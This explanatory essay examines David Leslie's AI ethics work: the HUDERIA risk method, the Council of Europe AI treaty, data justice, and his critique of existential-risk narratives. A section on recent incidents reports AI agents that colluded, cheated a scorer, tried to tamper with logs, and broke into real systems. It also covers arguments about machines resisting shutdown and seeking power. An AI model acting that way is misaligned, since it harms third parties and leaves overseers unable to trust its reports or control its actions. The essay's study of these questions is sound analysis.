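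The formula gives little weight to the number of people affected. Going from 10,000 people to more than a million adds only 1.5 points, so a grave harm to a small group still scores highly. If the agency's system affected only 5,000 people, the lost income would score 6.5 and remain a high risk. But the top bracket starts at a million people, so harm to a million adds as many points as harm to everyone alive. A catastrophe that threatened all of humanity but seemed unlikely would score 7, less than the 7.5 for wrongly stopped benefits. That limit is reasonable in a tool for sorting ordinary projects, but it makes the formula a poor guide to extreme risks.

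### What the states changed

The adopted text kept most of the structure, including the risk analysis, the four variables, the order of remedies and the repeated reviews. It even kept positionality reflection, in which officials consider whether their own background gives them power or puts them at a disadvantage.

HUDERAF recommended consulting affected people and relevant organisations even if the team had found no potential harm. The states softened this in the 2024 text, under which a team can consider engaging affected people, and the authorities or the team decide what form the engagement takes. Users may also change the order of the steps or apply only some of them.

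The adopted method drops the formula, the four levels of gravity and the risk thresholds. It also drops the "prohibitive" risk factors, which required a team to stop if, for instance, it could not establish a legal basis for the system. HUDERAF ended with an assurance case like Burr and Leslie's, but the adopted method ends with the mitigation plan, so a team never has to show in one argument that its measures worked.

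Removing the formula is defensible because a number can make a guess look like a measurement. But two agencies could now assess identical systems, reach opposite conclusions, and both say they followed HUDERIA.

Two less visible changes affect how the method treats rights. When a team had to choose which harms to address, HUDERAF put the most severe first and treated probability as secondary. The 2024 text has teams consider probability and severity together, which could lower the priority of a rare but devastating harm. HUDERAF also said that a cost-benefit calculation could not capture risks to human rights, but the adopted triage weighs a system's benefits against its risks. The welfare agency could therefore argue that the fraud it prevents outweighs the hardship of a few hundred honest claimants. A separate triage question, whether the use is compatible with human rights at all, protects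 those claimants. Leslie's view of dignity depends more on that question than on the weighing.

### The treaty behind it

The Framework Convention is the first legally binding treaty on AI and human rights. The Council of Europe adopted it on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September. It commits states to making the design, development and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States must also provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates, and must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks.

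HUDERIA is one way for states to meet the treaty's duty to manage risk. The Council of Europe describes it as guidance with no legal effect, and it is not an official aid to interpreting the treaty. A state may adapt it or use another method, as long as it meets the treaty's baseline.

The treaty gives states more leeway over private companies than over public authorities. Governments must address the risks that companies create, but they can either apply the treaty's principles to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, and the EU will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. States also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, though these must still comply with international human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defence. Most of the defence work that the Turing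 Institute now prioritises would therefore fall outside the treaty, which the institute's researchers helped to prepare for. During the negotiations, civil society organisations objected to both the leeway over companies and the security exemption.

The treaty was still not in force in late October 2026. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) listed 21 signatories, including the UK, the United States, Canada and Japan. Fifteen of the Council of Europe's 46 member states had signed individually. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

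The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It still needs four more, and at least three of those must come from member states because the EU, which has ratified, is not one. The treaty would then take effect after at least three months. Even if four states had ratified in early December 2026, it would not have taken effect until April 2027.

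### Trials and objections

Ukraine ran a pilot of HUDERIA in 2024 and 2025. Its Ministry of Digital Transformation gave each participating company a mentor with legal expertise. The companies' products included a video analytics platform, a tool that fills in doctors' reports, a fitness app and assistive technology for people managing autism or recovering from trauma. Leslie and Klymchuk report in *From Treaty to Practice* that participants wanted training in human rights, help checking compliance with the EU AI Act at the same time, and more examples of how severe a harm would be for different groups.

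The last request is significant because the states had removed HUDERAF's descriptions of gravity. In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the services of its AI Sandbox, a programme for testing new systems. Leslie and Klymchuk conclude that the method can lead to better products, but they describe no product that a company changed or abandoned. Neither is an independent judge, since Leslie led the writing of the method and Klymchuk advises a Ukrainian deputy minister.

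The Council of Europe opened a HUDERIA Academy in June 2025 to train officials and developers. It had also promised to provide detailed tools for applying the method that year. According to its *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025), the committee adopted the first part, a set of structured questions for the risk analysis, at its last meeting in November 2025. This part did not include the promised tools for stakeholder engagement. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026) announced in February 2026 that the Committee of Ministers had "approved" the questions, but the formal decision records only that the ministers' deputies "took note" of them.

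The main objection to HUDERIA is that it is not binding. An agency that expects an embarrassing result can skip the assessment or leave claimants out of it. Binding law has done more in at least one similar case. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that searched linked records for signs of benefit fraud, because the legislation behind it violated the right to private life.

Defenders of HUDERIA's flexibility usually argue that it lets the method work in many legal systems. The treaty's signatories include Japan, Uruguay and Switzerland, which have different courts, regulators and data laws. A fixed procedure could clash with some of these systems, and governments might refuse to use it. HUDERIA is also meant to fit alongside the EU AI Act and the American NIST framework for managing AI risk, so that companies don't have to do the same work twice.

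This is a good reason to let countries choose their own scoring rule, but a weaker one for making the involvement of affected people optional, because every legal system can accommodate a meeting with benefit claimants. States could have made involvement a minimum requirement and left the details to national law. Given his discourse ethics, Leslie should care more about that involvement than about the scoring.

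### Data justice

While HUDERIA was being developed, Leslie's team also worked on a project for the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that sponsors research on responsible AI. The project combined a review of academic work with a public survey and the experience of twelve partner organisations in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. The partners included Internet Bolivia, the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan and Digital Natives Academy in New Zealand. Much of the earlier writing on data ethics came from Europe and North America, and these partners brought in people who often live with data systems that others designed.

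*Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022) does not define data justice directly. It offers six "pillars", or themes for examining a project, which would raise different questions about the fraud-detection system:

- Power: who decided to search for fraud among benefit claimants, and who profits from the contract?
- Equity: would more accurate data help, or does the deeper problem lie in how the state treats poor people?
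- Access: could the agency use the same records to find people who are entitled to benefits but have never claimed them?
- Identity: do the categories in the data, such as "single-person household", fit how claimants live?
- Participation: did claimants help to decide what the system is for?
- Knowledge: does the agency take seriously what claimants and front-line staff know about why errors happen?

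The project produced separate guides for policymakers, developers and affected communities. Policymakers can use the pillars to examine what a data programme is for before they fund it, and communities can use them to challenge one that already exists. Developers have to consider more than the quality of their model. Under the participation pillar in *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), the guide for developers, all of these groups should decide together what direction data innovation takes.

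The data justice pillars cover questions that a rights assessment can miss. An agency could complete HUDERIA, make its fraud detection fairer and never consider using the data to find people who aren't receiving benefits they are entitled to. The assessment starts from the project the agency has proposed, so it can leave out alternatives like this one. Leslie's criticism of the companies that control AI also starts from a concern about who sets the agenda.

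The pillars are much less useful for settling a disagreement. A finance minister may think preventing fraud protects public support for benefits, while claimants may think the programme treats them as suspects. Both can answer all six sets of questions sincerely and still disagree. The pillars set no threshold at which a project fails, and they give claimants no power to stop one.

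## Why does he object to existential-risk and "frontier AI" narratives, and do the objections hold?

Leslie's questions about who chooses a data project, and for whose benefit, also apply to the largest AI companies. In 2023 governments and companies began to call the most capable general-purpose models "frontier AI" and to discuss them largely in terms of possible catastrophe. Leslie thinks the story of a dangerous superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, rests on a poor concept of intelligence. He traces the policy crisis of 2023 to weak enforcement, rapid scaling and concentrated power. He also thinks that year's summits avoided the question of who controls AI, and that attention to extreme risks hides present harms. These four objections are separate, so someone could reject his view of superintelligence and still accept his claims about power.

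### Is a dangerous superintelligence a confused idea?

In 2019 Leslie reviewed *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, for the journal *Nature*. Russell worries about the usual way of building AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and it finds the best way to achieve it. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a more capable machine may do more harm to it in pursuing the objective. The machine would also have a reason to stop anyone switching it off, since it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave.

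One of his examples is a household robot that roasts the family cat to feed a hungry child. Suppose the robot estimates a 95 percent chance that the dinner would please the parents, worth 10 points, and a 5 percent chance that it would horrify them, worth minus 100. Cooking without asking is worth 4.5 points on average (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100). Asking first is worth 9.5, because the parents would veto a dinner that horrified them. If the robot were certain the dinner would please them, it would gain nothing by asking.

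Leslie called Russell's account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent" and objected that it reduced intelligence to instrumental rationality, the skill of choosing means to a given end. Russell's other examples included a machine that gives everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and one that asphyxiates humanity to make the oceans less acidic. Leslie wrote that "one struggles to identify any intelligence here".

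Leslie is right about ordinary speech, because nobody would call a cook intelligent for roasting the cat. But Russell's argument doesn't depend on the word, since a machine that is very good at achieving objectives is just as dangerous whatever people call it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sets out the two ideas behind the argument. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of skill can go with any final goal. A robot might correctly predict that the family would be horrified and still cook the cat, because its objective gave their feelings no weight. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals give a system the same reasons to keep itself running and acquire resources.

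A better argument for scepticism than Leslie's is that a conceivable machine may never exist. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of the claim that AI systems would seek power, and calls for arguments strong enough to warrant the policy interest they have attracted. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) concludes that "strategic misalignment" has not appeared in 60 years, and that people should therefore become more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe.

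Seven months later, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to have joined mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

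In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake by an outside testing partner had connected them to the internet, according to *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026). Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

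A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute bears most directly on Leslie's objection. In July 2026 one of the same company's models, Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario, and telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When the institute asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. A real system therefore displayed the combination of skill and indifference that Leslie had found absurd in Russell's examples.

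Misalignment has now appeared, so if its absence was a reason for scepticism in 2025, there is less reason for scepticism now. The incidents still fall far short of a takeover. The OpenAI agents were cheating on a test, and nobody has shown that systems like them could permanently escape human control. Leslie could also point out that people had switched off safeguards and connected test machines to the internet by mistake. At both companies, outside investigators had access only on the company's terms. Anthropic's agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, but that access required Anthropic's consent.

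### Weak enforcement and concentrated power

Governments, companies and campaigners had spent years writing standards for AI before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Future Shock*, which Leslie wrote with Antonella Perini in 2024, asks why they were so unprepared for it. The title comes from Alvin Toffler's 1970 book about societies that change faster than people can adapt.

Part of their answer is that regulators did not enforce existing laws on data protection and intellectual property, and that many lacked staff who understood AI. They also say that the public had little influence over technical standards, that some companies used ethics as publicity, and that some governments helped those companies by deregulating.

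The rest of the answer is how generative AI grew. Companies trained larger models on data too vast for anyone to inspect, which made the models harder to understand and produced unexpected abilities. They then quickly released these models to millions of people, so any fault spread just as quickly. A few companies controlled the data, computing power and skills, so they largely set the pace.

Italy provides a small test of the enforcement argument. In spring 2023 its data protection authority used existing law to stop ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew the service for about a month and restored it after adding privacy notices, age checks, and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. Existing law could therefore change a new product when a regulator used it. But the order dealt with privacy, and better enforcement of privacy law would not have shown whether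 a model could break into other companies' computers.

People who worry about extreme risks agree with much of Leslie's diagnosis. In May 2024, a group that included Nobel laureates and writers of standard AI textbooks asked governments for fast-acting oversight bodies with far more money, and for rigorous risk assessments with enforceable consequences. In announcing their article, the University of Oxford (2024) compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the US Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. The group disagrees with Leslie mainly about what the new regulators should look for first.

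### The summits, and the laws that came later

In autumn 2023 the UK held its AI Safety Summit and the G7 countries ran their Hiroshima Process. Officials said humanity stood at a crossroads between enormous benefit and irreparable harm, but they produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes of conduct and national safety institutes with few powers. In *'Frontier AI,' Power, and the Public Interest* (2024), Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues argue that these measures fell far short of the rhetoric. If the moment really was historic, they argue, governments should have asked who sets the agenda for frontier AI, who controls the means of producing it, and who stands to gain or lose.

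The other side also complained about voluntary promises. Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher who works with people worried about both present and extreme risks, told TIME beforehand that the UK summit should move beyond "pinky promises from companies". A summit can't legislate, but binding rules followed elsewhere. The EU agreed on its AI Act in December 2023, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Three American states have since passed laws aimed at large frontier developers.

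| Law | Main duties | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

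The federal government has gone further, but less openly. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

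Leslie's description of the summits was accurate for 2023, but concern about catastrophe has since helped produce the kind of binding rules he found missing. His questions about control hold up better. The state laws require companies to manage danger but give the people affected no say in what the companies build. The release controls took power from companies but gave it to officials who do not explain how they use it, which is hardly an improvement by the standard of discourse ethics.

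Leslie and his co-authors want to treat AI as a global public utility. An electricity regulator typically controls prices and makes the company serve everyone in its area on fair terms. Their 2024 proposal adds democratic control and lets communities help set the agenda, so the public would influence what the technology is for as well as what it costs. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) also compares AI to electric infrastructure. It opens with AI companies' warnings about their own models, including an OpenAI report that some were close to helping novices create biological threats, so fear of extreme harm can lead to a demand for public control.

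The comparison with electricity has limits. Electricity is a standard, slow-changing product that usually comes from one local network, whereas several companies compete to build frontier models that may be out of date within months. There is no world government to run a global utility, and national governments have their own plans for AI, as the Turing Institute discovered. The companies will also resist. Brookings, an American think tank, reports that AI's financial backers are spending more on politics, and it sees local opposition to data centres as part of a wider fight over who controls AI. Public control might relieve the commercial pressure to release a model early, but it would not make the model safe, since a state laboratory can specify the wrong objective as easily as a private one.

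Three of Leslie's colleagues, Domínguez Hernández, Perini and Hadjiloizou, developed the political programme in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2025. They describe AI as a "sociotechnical ecology", a web of companies, workers, data and natural resources that depend on one another, and draw four imperatives from it:

1. Decentralise AI infrastructure.
2. Advance environmental justice, and give different traditions of knowledge a place in governance.
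3. Govern data, and the work of preparing it, across borders.
4. Strengthen international coordination, participation and solidarity.

The call for decentralisation conflicts most clearly with concerns about extreme risk. If a handful of companies can build the most dangerous models, a regulator has only those companies to inspect. Spreading the capacity widely would weaken their power but also make a dangerous model harder to stop.

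### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Leslie's public remarks on distraction are milder than his reputation as a critic might suggest. On 2 November 2023, during the UK summit, he led an AI Fringe event on children's rights and data justice with speakers from six continents. Queen Mary University of London's *Professor David Leslie Leads AI Fringe Event* (2023) quotes him saying that AI's effects on children had received too little attention and were "like a ticking timebomb". In the published remarks, he did not blame existential risk for this. Queen Mary also reported that, at another event in June 2024, he named the possible weaponisation of generative AI as a problem needing immediate attention.

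Leslie makes the stronger claim in a conference paper on which he is the last of twelve authors. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell et al., 2024) says that the emphasis on technical safety and catastrophic risk "has tended to draw attention away from" pressing social and ethical problems. It is referring to governments and summits in rich countries, where it says private interests and geopolitics help set the agenda.

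Their evidence is a review of 167 papers, from which they drew 14 categories of harm to individuals, society and the biosphere, including discrimination, misinformation and overdependence on AI. The review shows that researchers had documented many harms that the summits neglected. It doesn't establish that talk of existential risk caused the neglect, because it did not measure how much attention officials paid to each problem before and after 2023. Without talk of extinction, the same officials might have discussed economic growth instead of these harms.

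*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions the causal claims in one version of the distraction argument, which holds that warnings of extinction increase hype and investment, and that these then crowd out concern for present harms. ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the warnings, and more investment need not reduce concern about harm.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how these narratives affect the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate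 harms. People were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence that individuals don't have a fixed stock of worry. But a ministry has a fixed budget, limited staff, and a minister who can give only so many speeches. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open the question of funding and regulatory attention.

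The best evidence on institutions comes from the UK. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) analysed policy and found that the government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The narrative therefore affected policy, but it may not have displaced work on present harms, because a government can add a new concern without dropping an old one. Negotiators completed the EU AI Act and the Framework Convention, which address discrimination and other present harms, within seven months of the UK summit.

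Work on present harms did lose ground later. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Five months later the government told the Turing Institute to put defence first. These decisions fit Leslie's fear that a narrow agenda would push ethics aside, but the reasons ministers gave were crime, national security and defence, which makes national security a more likely cause of the shift than concern about extinction.

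The criticism has continued in 2026. In *AI's existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue that the public should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn of existential risks from their own technology. Leslie does not seem to have commented publicly this year on whether the incidents or the new laws have changed his view.

### How much evidence does an extreme risk need?

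A disagreement about evidence underlies the argument about attention. Domínguez Hernández, Leslie and their co-authors want an understanding of risk "grounded in robust evidence that is observable". Nobody can observe human extinction in advance, so this standard nearly rules out extinction risk before anyone considers the arguments.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the opposite standard, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher who helped run a Cambridge centre on existential risk, compares AI risk with the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold could make its seals fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly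 one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests this as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten humanity.

For a population of eight billion, even a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction means 800 deaths on average, and a 1 in 10,000 chance means 800,000. Price concludes that anyone who wants to set the risk aside must be extremely confident that it is negligible. Experts disagree about AI, but he does not consider the two sides equal, because wrongly dismissing the risk would do far more harm than wrongly investigating it.

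Governments can't pursue every catastrophe someone can imagine, so Price suggests listening to people with relevant expertise. Several leading AI scientists have raised this alarm, which makes his principle a strong reason to investigate the risk. It is a much weaker guide to how much of a budget the risk should get, because that depends on probabilities nobody can measure and on whether the money would help. Price wants governments to deal with both kinds of risk.

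Leslie's own work gives him reasons to agree with Price. His team's HUDERAF rules, which had assessors assume the worst case and put the most severe harms first, are close to Price's principle. His 2021 essay on data science included future generations among those whose interests science serves, and they would never exist if humanity went extinct. He can still object to who decides what counts as a threat, but he has less reason to require observable evidence before anyone takes a threat seriously.

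Kasirzadeh, who wrote with Leslie and others about language models in science in 2023, suggests how the two concerns could connect. Most writers on existential risk imagine a decisive event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. Kasirzadeh adds an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. For example, AI-generated falsehoods might destroy trust in elections while automation removes jobs faster than governments can support the workers. A state that had lost public trust and tax revenue might then fail to restore order after a cyberattack on its power grid.

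Leslie and his co-authors accept most of the steps in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. They argue that individual harms add up to social ones, that moderate harm to the planet can affect billions of people, and that some effects will be hard to reverse. The remaining step, permanent collapse, is a large one because societies have recovered from world wars and famines. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis has no more direct evidence for its last stage than Russell's does. But researchers can measure falling trust or repeated infrastructure failures long before a collapse, so the hypothesis comes closer to having the kind of evidence Leslie asks for.

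It also suggests policies that both sides could support. Whittlestone told TIME that work on present and future risks sometimes involves trade-offs, but that the two share many solutions. Incident reporting could be one. The new state laws require frontier developers to report critical safety failures, and a legislature could place a similar duty on a welfare agency whose software wrongly stops people's benefits.
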